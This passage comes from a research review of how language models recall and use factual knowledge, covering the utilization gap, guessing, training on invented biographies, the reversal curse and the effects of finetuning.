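Kazemnejad and colleagues ran each model 27 times, with three random seeds each for the extraction, the split into training and test facts, and the finetuning. The table gives the averages. The last two columns are shares of all LAMA facts.

| Model | Facts recalled (%) | Recalled facts ranked correctly (%) | Known and usable (%) | Known but unused (%) |
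|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 47.2 | 77.6 | 36.7 | 10.6 |
| RoBERTa | 36.8 | 78.5 | 28.9 | 7.9 |
| GPT-Neo | 35.3 | 80.8 | 28.5 | 6.8 |
| OPT | 34.4 | 81.8 | 28.2 | 6.3 |

BERT, for instance, recalled 47% of the 34,039 facts and ranked 78% of those correctly, so it could use about 37% of all the facts. It recalled roughly 16,000 facts but did not use about 3,600 of them in the task. Kazemnejad and colleagues call the facts that a model cannot recall gap 1 (53% for BERT) and the facts that it recalls but does not use gap 2 (10.6%). The utilization gap defined earlier is gap 2 as a share of the recalled facts, or 22.4%.

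RoBERTa recalled more facts than GPT-Neo, but the two models could use almost the same number. The percentages in the third column are harder to compare because each model's task was made from its own facts. OPT's 82% may partly reflect an easier set of facts, since OPT recalled fewer than the other models and those may have been the best known.

### More facts, more false sentences and new relations

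To test whether too little training data caused the gap, Kazemnejad and colleagues rebuilt the task from random subsets of each model's known facts. BERT ranked 53.7% correctly with a fifth of the facts, 70.2% with two fifths, 76.8% with four fifths and 77.6% with all of them. GPT-Neo stayed close to 81% throughout. They conclude that the amount of data does not explain the gap. The flattening of BERT's curve supports them, although BERT clearly needed several thousand facts to reach that plateau.

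Kazemnejad and colleagues also varied the number of false sentences per fact in training. When they increased it from 6 to 30, accuracy rose from 76.0% to 79.7% for BERT, from 76.6% to 79.3% for RoBERTa and from 79.7% to 82.7% for OPT. GPT-Neo improved slightly up to 18 false sentences and then averaged about 76%, with a standard deviation of 22 points, which suggests that some runs failed. Training with more false sentences closed a small part of the gap, although they read these results as no change. Even at its best, BERT still missed a fifth of its known facts.

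Changing the relations had a much larger effect. In this test, the models were finetuned on 60% of the relation types and tested on the rest. For example, a model might be finetuned on birthplaces and employers, then asked about native languages. The models had recalled all of these facts correctly under the soft prompts.

| Model | Same relations in training and test (%) | New relations in the test (%) |
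|---|---|---|
| BERT | 77.6 | 24.7 |
| RoBERTa | 78.5 | 35.6 |
| GPT-Neo | 80.8 | 13.1 |
| OPT | 81.8 | 9.8 |

Unfamiliar names do not explain the fall, since BERT scored about the same on new relations whether the people and places had occurred in the finetuning data (24.5%) or not (23.6%). All four models remained far above a random choice, so some of what they had learned carried over. But finetuning had taught them something closer to a separate procedure for each relation than a general procedure of recalling the answer and comparing it with the sentence. OPT, which did best on familiar relations, did worst on new ones.

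### Larger models recalled more and used about the same share

| Model | Facts recalled (%) | Recalled facts ranked correctly (%) | Known and usable (%) | Known but unused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 36.8 | 68.4 | 25.1 | 11.6 |
| OPT 350M | 38.4 | 74.5 | 28.6 | 9.8 |
| OPT 1.3B | 44.0 | 74.9 | 32.9 | 11.1 |
| OPT 2.7B | 47.6 | 74.6 | 35.5 | 12.1 |
| OPT 6.7B | 50.9 | 38.2 | 19.4 | 31.5 |
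| OPT 13B | 54.1 | 71.6 | 38.7 | 15.3 |
| LLaMA 7B | 69.5 | 75.5 | 52.8 | 16.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | 70.1 | 75.1 | 52.9 | 17.3 |

The last column is the difference between recalled and usable facts. Kazemnejad and colleagues report values for gap 2 that are two to four points lower at these sizes but follow the same trend. Recall nearly doubled from the smallest OPT model to LLaMA, while the share of recalled facts that the finetuned model used stayed near 75%, so the number of known but unused facts grew. An OPT model needed about a hundred times as many weights as the smallest version to use as many facts (38.7%) as the smallest version could recall (36.8%).

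This trend rests on few runs of the largest models: two for OPT 13B, four for LLaMA 7B and one for LLaMA 13B. OPT 6.7B did badly every time, and Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that something went wrong in its pretraining. They also do not explain why the smallest OPT scored 68.4% here but 81.8% in the main experiment. That difference is larger than any between model sizes, apart from the 6.7B model. The results therefore support the claim that a gap persisted up to 13 billion weights, but they don't show whether it slowly widened or narrowed.

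### Correct answers that may have been guesses

XTRAEVAL counts a fact as known if the model completes it correctly. If some of BERT's 16,000 correct completions were lucky guesses, a later error on one of those facts would not be a failure to use knowledge the model had.

The risk is considerable for soft prompts, as Zhong and colleagues showed with their network of random weights. Their prompts got 50.8% right with the smaller BERT and 19.9% with the random network. On the relation "continent", the random network scored 72.3%, because 72% of the places in that part of LAMA are in Antarctica and the prompt had learned to produce that answer. BERT with a tuned prompt scored 86.3%, but it also placed Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica.

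Small changes in wording can have the same effect. Adding "a" before the blank in the template for a person's position raised the share of people for whom BERT predicted "bishop" from 9.5% to 50.9%.

With tuned prompts, BERT correctly predicted 75.6% of the 10,546 facts that Zhong and colleagues' controls could also predict, and 33.0% of the rest. Roughly half of its correct answers were therefore on facts that a control could predict. BERT surely stores some of those facts too, since it got 41.5% of them right even with handwritten templates.

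In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) collected a new set of facts from Wikidata with the same relations as LAMA, but in which every answer to a relation occurs equally often. With handwritten templates, the larger BERT's accuracy fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on the new set. The five most common correct answers to a relation cover 48.0% of the facts in LAMA but only 7.8% in the new set. BERT's answers hardly adapted to this change, as its five most frequent answers made up 57.9% of its responses on LAMA and 52.2% on the new set.

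Cao and colleagues then blanked out the subject, leaving BERT with prompts like "___ was born in ___". For more than half of the relations, BERT's answers with and without the subject had a correlation above 0.6. They describe this behaviour as guided guessing, in which the template mostly determines the answer and the subject has a moderate influence. They also found that the highest-scoring automatically discovered prompts were those whose subject-free answers best matched the answer frequencies in LAMA. For the relation "work location", replacing "used to work in" with "was born in" raised accuracy from 11.0% to 40.3%, even though the new template is about birthplace.

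BERT still showed some knowledge on the evenly spread set, where it was right 16.5% of the time, compared with 1.7% for always giving the most common answer. An even spread also requires more facts with rare answers, which BERT may have read about less often, so part of the drop may reflect harder facts. Qin and Eisner found that soft prompts still helped somewhat when no answer appeared in both the training and the test facts.

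The effect of guessing on the utilization gap is less clear, because guesses could make the gap look larger or smaller than it is. Suppose that half of BERT's known facts were guesses and that the finetuned model used every fact in the other half. It would then need to get only 55% of the guessed facts right to reach its overall score of 78%, and there would be no utilization gap. But the finetuned model can guess too. It is trained on thousands of facts with the same relations and can learn that "Antarctica" is usually the right continent, in which case guesses raise its score and hide failures on facts it knew. The drop on new relations fits this second possibility, because learning to answer "Antarctica" doesn't help with questions about native languages. If half of the known facts were guesses and the finetuned model got all of them wrong when the relations changed, BERT's accuracy would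 fall by up to 50 points, and it fell by 53. OPT's fell by 72, which is harder to explain this way.

Two checks would settle much of this: building the task only from facts that Zhong and colleagues' controls cannot predict, and finetuning a network with random weights on the ranking task. Kazemnejad and colleagues report neither. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* found that some prompts miss facts, but this matters less here because a missed fact never enters the task.

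Later papers still define a known fact in different ways. *From Parameters to Prompts* (2025) counts a fact as known if at least one context elicits it, so trying more contexts lets more guesses count as knowledge. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* requires correct answers across phrasings and also in the reverse direction, from tail to head, which would rule out most guesses.

### A harder test, or a lost fact

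A model that knows a fact may still fail the ranking task, because the right sentence has to score higher than each of more than 350 others. If mistakes on different sentences were independent, a model that wrongly preferred a false sentence once in about 1,400 comparisons would rank only 0.9993³⁵⁰ ≈ 78% of the facts correctly. Real mistakes are not independent, since most of the false sentences are easy to reject, but the calculation shows that a utilization gap of 22% doesn't necessarily mean the model is often confused about what it knows.

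The completion test is no easier by that measure, because the right word also has to score higher than thousands of others. The more important difference is that a completion uses an output layer pretrained on billions of words, while the ranking score comes from a layer that starts with random weights and learns from fewer than 10,000 facts in BERT's case. Kazemnejad and colleagues do not report which false sentences the models chose. If BERT mostly chose "earned a degree from Stanford", it failed to apply the fact, but if it mostly chose "was born in Harvard", it failed to match the sentence to the question.

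Recent work on larger models suggests that recognising a fact and producing it are partly separate abilities even without finetuning on a task. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that the two abilities emerge at different points in training, in the same order across model families and sizes. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tracked 230 facts through 105 published checkpoints from the training of OLMo-3-7B. They tested each fact in six formats, including completion, open questions, multiple choice and judging whether a statement is true.

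If the model had a single store of facts, a fact it could retrieve in one format should also be available in any other format it had learned to handle. This prediction failed for 47.9% of the 1,031 fact-format pairs that could test it, and for 50.3% in a model with 32 billion weights. Facts that the model could already generate usually became available in the other formats too, while facts it could only recognise often did not. XTRAEVAL goes from generating to recognising, where Elhelo and colleagues found fewer failures, so a difference in format alone may not explain its whole gap.

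The remaining possibility is that finetuning erased facts the model had at the start. Kazemnejad and colleagues used a low learning rate to prevent this, but they did not rerun the soft prompts on the finetuned models, so they cannot rule it out. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) links such forgetting to training on unknown facts, so training only on recalled facts gives some protection, but less if many of those facts were guesses. A fact may also survive finetuning without affecting the answer, as Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) show in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*.

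The design rules out some simpler explanations for the errors. The models had produced every right answer before, so they were capable of supplying them. Word overlap cannot distinguish the Harvard sentence from the Stanford one. The models also got most test facts right on familiar relations, so they had learned the task.

### Successors on newer models

No study of models from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the whole procedure of extracting facts, building a task from them and finetuning on it. The closest successor, *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026), tested 11 models with 2 to 27 billion weights, including Qwen3.8-27B, on 70 relations.

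For each relation, they gave every answer an arbitrary new label. For "continent", Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They then finetuned all of the model's weights on sentences about a fictional novel in which the emblem of Italy is the crab. These sentences never mentioned continents. Finally, they asked for the emblems of places that were not in the training data. A model that has learned "crab" for Paris can answer correctly for Munich only if it uses information it already has about the two cities. All the models learned their training examples perfectly.

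To partly correct for guessing, Mehri and Schütze compute accuracy separately for each answer and average the results, so always choosing the most common label scores no better than chance. They compare two predictors of how well the new labels generalize to new subjects. One is recall, the pretrained model's accuracy on the original relation. The other is linear readability, the accuracy of a linear probe that predicts the original answer from the hidden state at the subject's name.

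| Predictor | Correlation with accuracy on new subjects | Same, holding the other predictor fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readability | 0.87 to 0.92 | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Recall | 0.63 to 0.74 | 0.40 to 0.58 |

The ranges cover the 11 models. Linear readability kept a correlation of at least 0.70 when Mehri and Schütze also controlled for the number of answers, the number of training subjects and how often the subjects occur in a large pretraining corpus. The errors fit the same pattern. Mehri and Schütze translated each wrong label from the finetuned models back into the answer it stood for, so that "zebra" for Munich became "Asia". After splitting the credit among several possible explanations, they attributed 21.5% of the errors to the probe's top three answers and 11.5% to the pretrained model's own top three. The shares fell to 8.8% and 7.3% when they shuffled the wrong answers among subjects.

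Mehri and Schütze call facts inert when a model can recall them but cannot build on them in a given task. Their results are the most direct support on recent models for the third of the six explanations, that the form in which a model stores facts limits what finetuning can access. But the probe and the finetuned model solve nearly the same problem. Both learn to sort the same subjects into the same groups, and only the names of the groups differ, so the success of one should predict the success of the other.

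Mehri and Schütze's experiment also differs from XTRAEVAL in two ways. They do not limit the test to subjects that the model recalled correctly, so they report no utilization gap. The model also has to infer that the emblem depends on the continent, so it may fail because it missed the rule rather than because it could not use the fact.

Other recent studies finetune a model on new facts, so it has certainly seen them. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) reports that models recalled such facts almost perfectly after a few passes over the data. On questions that required chaining facts together, they scored 61% or lower, and the gap remained in larger models.

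In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) isolated the effect of the form of a request. They trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small model from 2023, on a set of invented capitals. One copy saw each capital only in statements such as "The capital of A is B", while the other saw it in five forms, including questions and labelled entries. They then gave both copies identical training on new capitals, in statements only. Both copies completed the statements for the new capitals correctly more than 99% of the time. When prompted with a list entry, "- Capital of X:", which neither had seen in training, the copy first trained only on statements got 0.0% right and the other got 97.7%.

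The ability to answer in a new form also carried over between relations. After earlier training on currencies instead of capitals, in only two forms, the model still retrieved 90.0% of the new capitals from list entries. After training on capitals with the wrong answers, it retrieved 63.9%. In XTRAEVAL, however, practice on some relations helped little with others. Jang and colleagues' request forms differ only in wording and punctuation, while a ranking task requires the model to compare its answer with a sentence. The two studies also use different models and facts. Jang and colleagues' result still shows that a model can score 0% on facts it has learned almost perfectly, and that training on different facts can remove the failure.

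## Models trained on invented biographies

Kazemnejad and colleagues could not tell how many of their models' correct completions were guesses, because nobody knows exactly what is in the web text those models were trained on. Such a model may answer a question about Abraham Lincoln's birthplace by drawing on his biography or by repeating the answer from a copy of the question in its training text. Researchers can remove this uncertainty by training a model from scratch on invented facts. They then know every sentence in the training text, how often the model was trained on each one and how often a guess would be right.

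In Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person has a unique name and six attributes: a birth date, a birth city (one of 200), a university (one of 300), a major (one of 100), an employer (one of 263) and a work city. The employer determines the work city, but Allen-Zhu and Li drew the other five attributes independently at random, so none of those five helps predict another.

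Each biography has six sentences, one for each attribute. One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." Allen-Zhu and Li trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on the biographies alone. They then finetuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the same questions about the other half. The model had been trained on the second group's biographies, but not on any questions about them.

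### One biography or five

When each person had one biography, with the sentences always in the same order, the model memorised the text. Given the words before an attribute, it predicted the attribute's first token with more than 99% accuracy. After finetuning on questions about half of the people, it correctly answered nearly every question about them, but only 9.7% of the questions about the other half. A version with 682 million weights also failed, even after training on each biography 1,350 times.

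Allen-Zhu and Li then changed how the biographies presented the same facts:

| Biographies used in pretraining | Correct answers about the other half (%) |
|---|---|
| One, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7 |
| One, sentences in a random order | 4.4 |
| Five with different wording, fixed order | 41 |
| Five with the same wording, random orders | 70 |
| Five with different wording, random orders | 96.6 |

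Allen-Zhu and Li kept the number of training steps the same, so the gain did not come from more training. A model with one biography per person was trained on each biography about 540 times, while a model with five per person was trained on each about 108 times.

Forgetting is an unlikely explanation too. These results come from finetuning with LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small matrices added to some of them. Full finetuning, which can overwrite the pretrained weights, did worse. Accuracy also varied with an attribute's position in the text. When each person had one biography, with the attributes in a fixed order, the model got 33% of the birth dates right, far more than any other attribute. The birth date was the only attribute that came directly after the name.

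Accuracy also improved for people whose own biographies stayed the same. Allen-Zhu and Li added a second group of 100,000 "celebrities", each with five reworded and shuffled biographies, and finetuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on the original group, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With more natural biographies written by a LLaMA model, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books instead of the celebrity biographies did not help, so the added text apparently has to resemble the original biographies.

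Another remedy was to mix the questions into pretraining. With one biography per person and questions about half of the people, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. But questions made up 80% of the entries, a much higher share than in ordinary training text. The model also learned in an unusual order, first picking up facts from the questions and later connecting them to the biographies.

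### What the model links a fact to

To find out why rewriting helps, Allen-Zhu and Li trained two activation probes on the pretrained model. Both take the last layer's hidden states as input and slightly adjust the vectors that represent the input tokens.

The first probe reads a biography at six positions, each just before an attribute, and predicts the attributes still to come. When the model had trained on one biography per person, the probe predicted the employer with 99.5% accuracy from the position right before it, but with only about 2% accuracy from earlier positions. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, it predicted all six attributes with close to 100% accuracy from the first position, before any of them had appeared.

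The second probe receives only a person's name. Its accuracy closely followed the accuracy of the finetuned model across the different kinds of biography.

These results suggest that the model trained on a fixed order had learned to predict Anya's employer from her name together with her birth date, birth city, university and major. Next-token training does not discourage this, because those details always come before the employer in the biographies, but a question contains only her name. Shuffling changes which attributes come before the employer, so only the name is always available to predict it.

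A dataset with partly fixed sentence order supports this. Allen-Zhu and Li shuffled the sentences in pairs, keeping the birth date before the birth city, the university before the major, and the employer before the work city. The first probe then predicted the second attribute of a pair much better when the text had already mentioned the first attribute, even though the biographies varied in other ways.

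As in Mehri and Schütze's experiment, the second probe and the finetuned model solve nearly the same problem, so their agreement is partly expected. The comparison between datasets is better evidence, because the same kind of probe failed on one model and succeeded on another that had learned the same facts from different text. The probe's own training therefore cannot explain its success. Where the first probe had failed, it still failed when given additional trainable weights inside the model, which is evidence against the attribute being there in a form slightly too complicated for a linear classifier.

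The gap between probes and finetuned models therefore depends heavily on the choice of probe. A prompt probe that supplies Anya's biography up to her employer would recover the fact, but an activation probe that reads only her name would not, and so would correctly predict the finetuned model's failure.

Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a BERT-style model, which fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. After finetuning, it did well on birth dates and majors but poorly on the other attributes, no matter how varied the biographies were. They explain that such a model can fill in "Bellevue" from the state abbreviation next to it, so training does little to connect the city with the person.

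### From a stored birth date to a yes or no

A fact that the model can retrieve from a name may still be hard to use. In Part 3.2 of the series, *Knowledge Manipulation* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li started from the models trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person. When asked directly, these models could give nearly every birth date and 98% of the majors.

Even direct retrieval sometimes failed. A model that gave a full birth date correctly could fail when asked only for the year, which always came after the month and day in the biographies. If the biographies always mentioned the employer before the work city, the model could give both in that order but did much worse when it had to give the city first.

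The question "Was Anya Briar Forger born in an even month?" requires several steps:

1. Combine the tokens of the name to identify the person.
2. Retrieve her birth month, October.
3. Work out that October is the tenth month and that ten is even.
4. Output "Yes".

If the model writes "October" before answering, the word becomes part of the input, and the model can process it from the first layer up with only the last two steps left. If it has to answer immediately, all the steps must fit into one pass through its 12 layers. Hidden states at earlier tokens can pass intermediate results to later ones, but only to higher layers. Finetuned classifiers like those in the previous sections always have this restriction, because they compute a label from one hidden state without writing any intermediate text.

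Allen-Zhu and Li finetuned some models on questions with bare answers. They finetuned others with the relevant attribute written before the answer in half of the training examples, then tested these models with and without this written step. For the tasks about majors, they gave each of the 100 majors an arbitrary rank from 0 to 99. The table shows accuracy (%) on people who did not appear in the finetuning questions.

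| Task (number of people in training) | Guessing | No written step in training or test | Written step in training only | Written step in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? (10,000) | 50.0 | 75.9 | 80.3 | 94.2 |
| Is the birth month even? (50,000) | 50.0 | 95.3 | 97.5 | 99.5 |
| Which of two people has the later birth month? (50,000) | 54.2 | 85.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Remainder when the major's rank is divided by 5 (50,000) | 20.0 | 31.6 | 34.2 | 99.3 |
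| Which of two majors ranks higher? (50,000) | 50.5 | 53.9 | 55.0 | 99.6 |
| Difference between the ranks of two majors (50,000) | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 98.4 |

Practice with written steps hardly helped unless the model could also write them during the test. When it could, most of the remaining errors came from retrieval. In the first row, the model wrote the correct month for 91.0% of the people. If it always answered correctly in those cases and guessed in the rest, it would score 91.0 + 9.0/2 = 95.5%, close to the measured 94.2%. Finetuning the model on direct questions beforehand raised its accuracy without a written step only from 75.9% to 76.4%.

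The models learned to sort the 12 birth months into two groups without writing anything first, but they needed tens of thousands of examples to do it. "Failure" is therefore too strong a word for the birth month results, though it does describe the results for majors. In a larger experiment with 2.5 million training examples, a 24-layer model still did little better than chance at comparing majors.

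A single pass was enough when the task only renamed each attribute. Without a written step, the models trained on 50,000 people gave the rank of a person's major correctly 91.7% of the time, but they gave the remainder after dividing that rank by 5 correctly only 31.6% of the time. Mehri and Schütze's emblem task, which gives every continent an arbitrary new label, is also a renaming task.

The reason grouping is so much harder is unclear. If a hidden state has a separate direction for each month, a linear layer could in principle answer "Yes" by adding up the six for even-numbered months. A yes-or-no label may carry little information about which stored fact the task depends on. A model can also fit such labels by memorising them for each person in the training data, which does not help with anyone else.

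### Facts that work in only one direction

The fourth kind of task gives a person's attributes and asks for the name. The models scored close to 0%, even when the question listed all six attributes and asked only for the first name. Rewording the biographies, shuffling their sentences and mixing questions into pretraining did not help. Accuracy improved only when the biographies mentioned some attributes before the name.

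In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) independently found the same failure in models already pretrained on ordinary text. They finetuned the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion weights, on statements about fictitious celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For some celebrities the name always came first, and for others the description did. They rewrote each fact 30 times without changing that order.

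| Order in training | Questions in the same order (%) | Questions in the reverse order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50.0% is lower partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. For the reversed questions, Berglund and colleagues also compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training data and detected no difference. The right answer was therefore not ranked just below another one at the output, as this report's sixth explanation would require. The training data also included facts about other celebrities in both orders, so the model had examples of reversible statements.

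The models can reverse a statement when it is in the prompt, so their failure to reverse one seen only in training comes from what training changes. Learning to predict the next token in "Alice's husband is Bob" makes "Bob" more likely after "Alice's husband is", but does not directly make "Alice" more likely after "Bob's wife is".

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, proved a version of this for a one-layer transformer with simplified attention. After training only on facts that name each woman's husband, the model gives Alice the same logit as every other candidate when asked for Bob's wife. They also proved that training on sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" as well can solve the problem, although these sentences contain no information about who is married to whom.

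A simplified case with one couple shows how this can work. Ignoring the words for the relations, the weights form a small table, with a row for each name in the input and a column for each name in the output:

| | Output "Alice" | Output "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| Input "Alice" | 0 at first, 1 with the added sentences | 1 |
| Input "Bob" | *x* | 0 at first, 1 with the added sentences |

The entry *x* is the link from Bob back to Alice. Training does not set it directly, but in this kind of network gradient descent favours weights with a small nuclear norm, the sum of the table's singular values, which tends to be smaller when the rows resemble each other. Without the added sentences, the norm is 1 + |*x*|, which is smallest at *x* = 0, so the reverse link stays empty. With them, it is

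√(3 + *x*² + 2|1 − *x*|)

which is 2.24 at *x* = 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 at *x* = 1. The cheapest solution now includes the reverse link.

When Ma and colleagues finetuned a pretrained 1-billion-parameter model on data with such sentences, its success rate on reversed questions rose from near zero to 50%. This result contradicts Allen-Zhu and Li's conclusion that generative models cannot do inverse search unless the training data contain the reversed facts, although the model still failed on half of the reversed questions.

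### Repairing access through the training data

A more direct remedy is to add the missing forms to the training data. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts either through finetuning or in the prompt. The finetuned model had near-zero accuracy on reversals of Berglund and colleagues' celebrity facts because it always preferred names it had been trained to output. With the facts in the prompt, the model was nearly perfect.

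Lampinen and colleagues then used this strength to improve the finetuning data. They had a model write rephrasings, reversals and other consequences of the facts in its prompt, and added these to the training text. Finetuning on the larger set worked about as well on the celebrities as putting the facts in the prompt. In a separate test, they used 110 real categories of animals and objects, disguised with nonsense words. Ordinary finetuning handled some of these reversals better than chance, possibly because related facts provided another route to the answer. For example, training on the fact that eagles have wings could help a model connect eagles with birds.

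Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, do not need a model to write the new text. They train on every passage twice, once as written and once backwards with names kept intact, which greatly improves reversals. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes a similar approach to small collections of documents. Further training on the originals was ineffective, so the method first generates a larger and more varied set of texts from them.

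These remedies work partly by supplying the fact in the form needed for the test. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) tested whether the benefit extends to facts without such additions. They taught Gemini 2.5 Flash two sets of invented facts, with different names and partly different properties, and added written-out inferences for only one set. On the other set, the model did not do measurably better than it did after ordinary finetuning.

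That result seems to conflict with the celebrity effect, where rewriting some people's biographies helped the model answer questions about people whose biographies stayed the same. But in that experiment both groups had the same kinds of attributes, and the questions went from name to attribute, as the text did, whereas Chaudhry and colleagues tested reversals and chains of facts.

Training the model to think before answering did carry over to the second set. Thinking helped most when several facts led to the answer. On pure reversals it still fell well short of having the facts in the prompt, because the model mostly worked by trial and error. It named a celebrity, recalled that celebrity's description, compared it with the question and moved on to another name, which uses the stored facts only in their original direction.

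It is also unclear whether a repaired model stores one fact or two. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in hidden words, so the models sometimes had to predict the name from the description. BERT-Large correctly answered 86.4% of the reversed celebrity questions, and Gemma-3 4B correctly answered 45.0%. Both scored 0% when training never hid the name.

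Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the hidden states for each fact and its reverse and found them far apart. A linear probe was also poor at telling whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to certain other facts. They conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries, though a nonlinear link between them remains possible.

Training a model to output names is not enough by itself to make reversal work. Chaudhry and colleagues also trained their model to produce random names from the celebrity dataset, with no description attached. After ordinary finetuning, the model still failed on the reversed questions, even with 16 attempts.

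### From invented facts to web text

The experiments with invented biographies show that a model can reproduce a fact almost perfectly in its original context and still be unable to answer a question about it. How often this happens in models trained on web text depends on how that text presents each fact. Facts about famous people appear in many wordings and orders, much like those about Allen-Zhu and Li's celebrities. Golovneva and colleagues argue that the reversal problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens because most facts are rare, and a rare fact may never appear in the direction that a question requires.

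The training schedule differs too. Allen-Zhu and Li's models trained on the same biographies hundreds of times, while a model in ordinary pretraining may encounter a fact only occasionally. According to *Facts in Stats* (2025), Chang and colleagues added fictional facts during pretraining and found many small gains that gradually faded unless the fact came up again.

*Hubble* (2025) mixed biographies into 100 billion tokens of training text for models of 1 and 8 billion weights, which is closer to realistic conditions. Personal details were harder to extract after training on paraphrased biographies than on exact copies, which looks like the opposite of Allen-Zhu and Li's finding. However, the format that extracted details from the larger model with 100% accuracy supplied the rest of the biography around the missing detail, which favours a model that has memorised the exact text. With paraphrased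 biographies, the results also depended on the format and the model's size, and the smaller model could not generate the details at all.

A model may also use facts learned in finetuning differently from facts learned in pretraining. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o could not combine two invented facts without writing out the first step, but could do so when one of the facts was real. Results on invented facts added by finetuning, such as those of Berglund and colleagues, may therefore exaggerate how hard it is for models to use knowledge from pretraining.

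The limit on what a model can do in one pass has also changed. In 2023, GPT-4 could give the birth dates of well-known people with 99% accuracy. But when Allen-Zhu and Li asked it to compare the birth dates of people born between 1900 and 1910 without writing the dates down, it was right only 52.3% of the time. They suspected that larger models would not easily overcome the problem.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested whether newer models could immediately answer questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. GPT-4 got 9.7% of these two-step questions right and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Always giving the most common answer would score less than 5%. Gemini's questions were followed by meaningless filler tokens, which give the model more positions at which to compute but no written intermediate answer.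 Without them, it scored 46%. Small models' failure to use a retrieved fact in one pass is therefore not a general limit on language models, though Gemini 3 Pro got only 34% of three-step questions right.

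## What finetuning preserves, distorts and suppresses

If a model knew a fact before finetuning but gets it wrong afterwards, it may have lost the fact, or it may still hold it without using it. Kazemnejad and colleagues could not tell which, because they did not retest their models' recall after finetuning. Other researchers have compared frozen and finetuned copies of the same model, or probed one model before and after finetuning. Most of them studied grammar or images, so their results apply only by analogy to facts such as which university Obama attended.

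### Frozen models against finetuned ones

Full finetuning usually beats probes when the test examples resemble the training examples, because it can change the hidden states to suit the task. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, measured the difference on questions about semantic roles, such as "Who took a walk?", which a model answers by marking words in a sentence. They pretrained four small models on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia and trained three versions of each: one with the pretrained layers frozen, one fully finetuned, and one with layers frozen at random weights. The table gives F1 scores. The model sizes exclude the weights of the token vectors.

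| Weights | Random layers | Frozen pretrained layers | Full finetuning | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 | 0.60 |
| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 | 0.51 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 | 0.47 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 | 0.47 |

The normalized score is the share of the finetuned model's lead over random layers that the frozen model already has:

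score = (F1 frozen − F1 random) / (F1 full − F1 random)

The score is 12.2/20.4 = 0.60 for the smallest model and 18.6/39.7 = 0.47 for the largest. It falls with size because the further gain from finetuning more than doubled, while the gain from what the models learned about semantic roles in pretraining grew by only about half.

Griffiths and Musolesi trained the token vectors even in the "frozen" models, because pretraining had never used the marker that separates the question from the sentence. When they probed the pretrained layers without any such adaptation, F1 was only 10 to 26%, although those probes had just 500 training examples. The largest finetuned model's extra 21 points may have come from making stored information easier to use, or from learning about roles from the labelled questions. Training the random layers in full on the same questions would help to distinguish these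 explanations.

Probe results can also help predict how well a model will do after finetuning. In *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*, Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022) ran seven grammatical and semantic probes on each of the 12 layers of 25 models, then finetuned the models on six classification tasks. A linear regression on the best three probe results for each task predicted the finetuned accuracy with 42 to 81% less error than a regression on random numbers. The improvement was smallest for a textual inference task similar to MNLI.

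These figures are probably too favourable. There are 95,284 ways to choose three results from 84, so with only 25 models some choices will fit well by luck. Twenty of the 25 were copies that Zhu and colleagues had damaged by training them on scrambled text, and the probes may mainly have measured that damage. Even a perfect prediction would only show that models which encode more tend to do better after finetuning, and a given model could still ignore a feature it encodes.

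### How a new output layer distorts features

The comparison can reverse under distribution shift, when the test examples differ systematically from the training examples. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this on ten shifts in image classification in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022). For one shift, they trained a model on sketches and tested it on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same things. The table gives average accuracy (%).

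| What they trained | Test images like the training images | Shifted test images |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Output layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Output layer first, then all weights | 85.7 | 68.9 |

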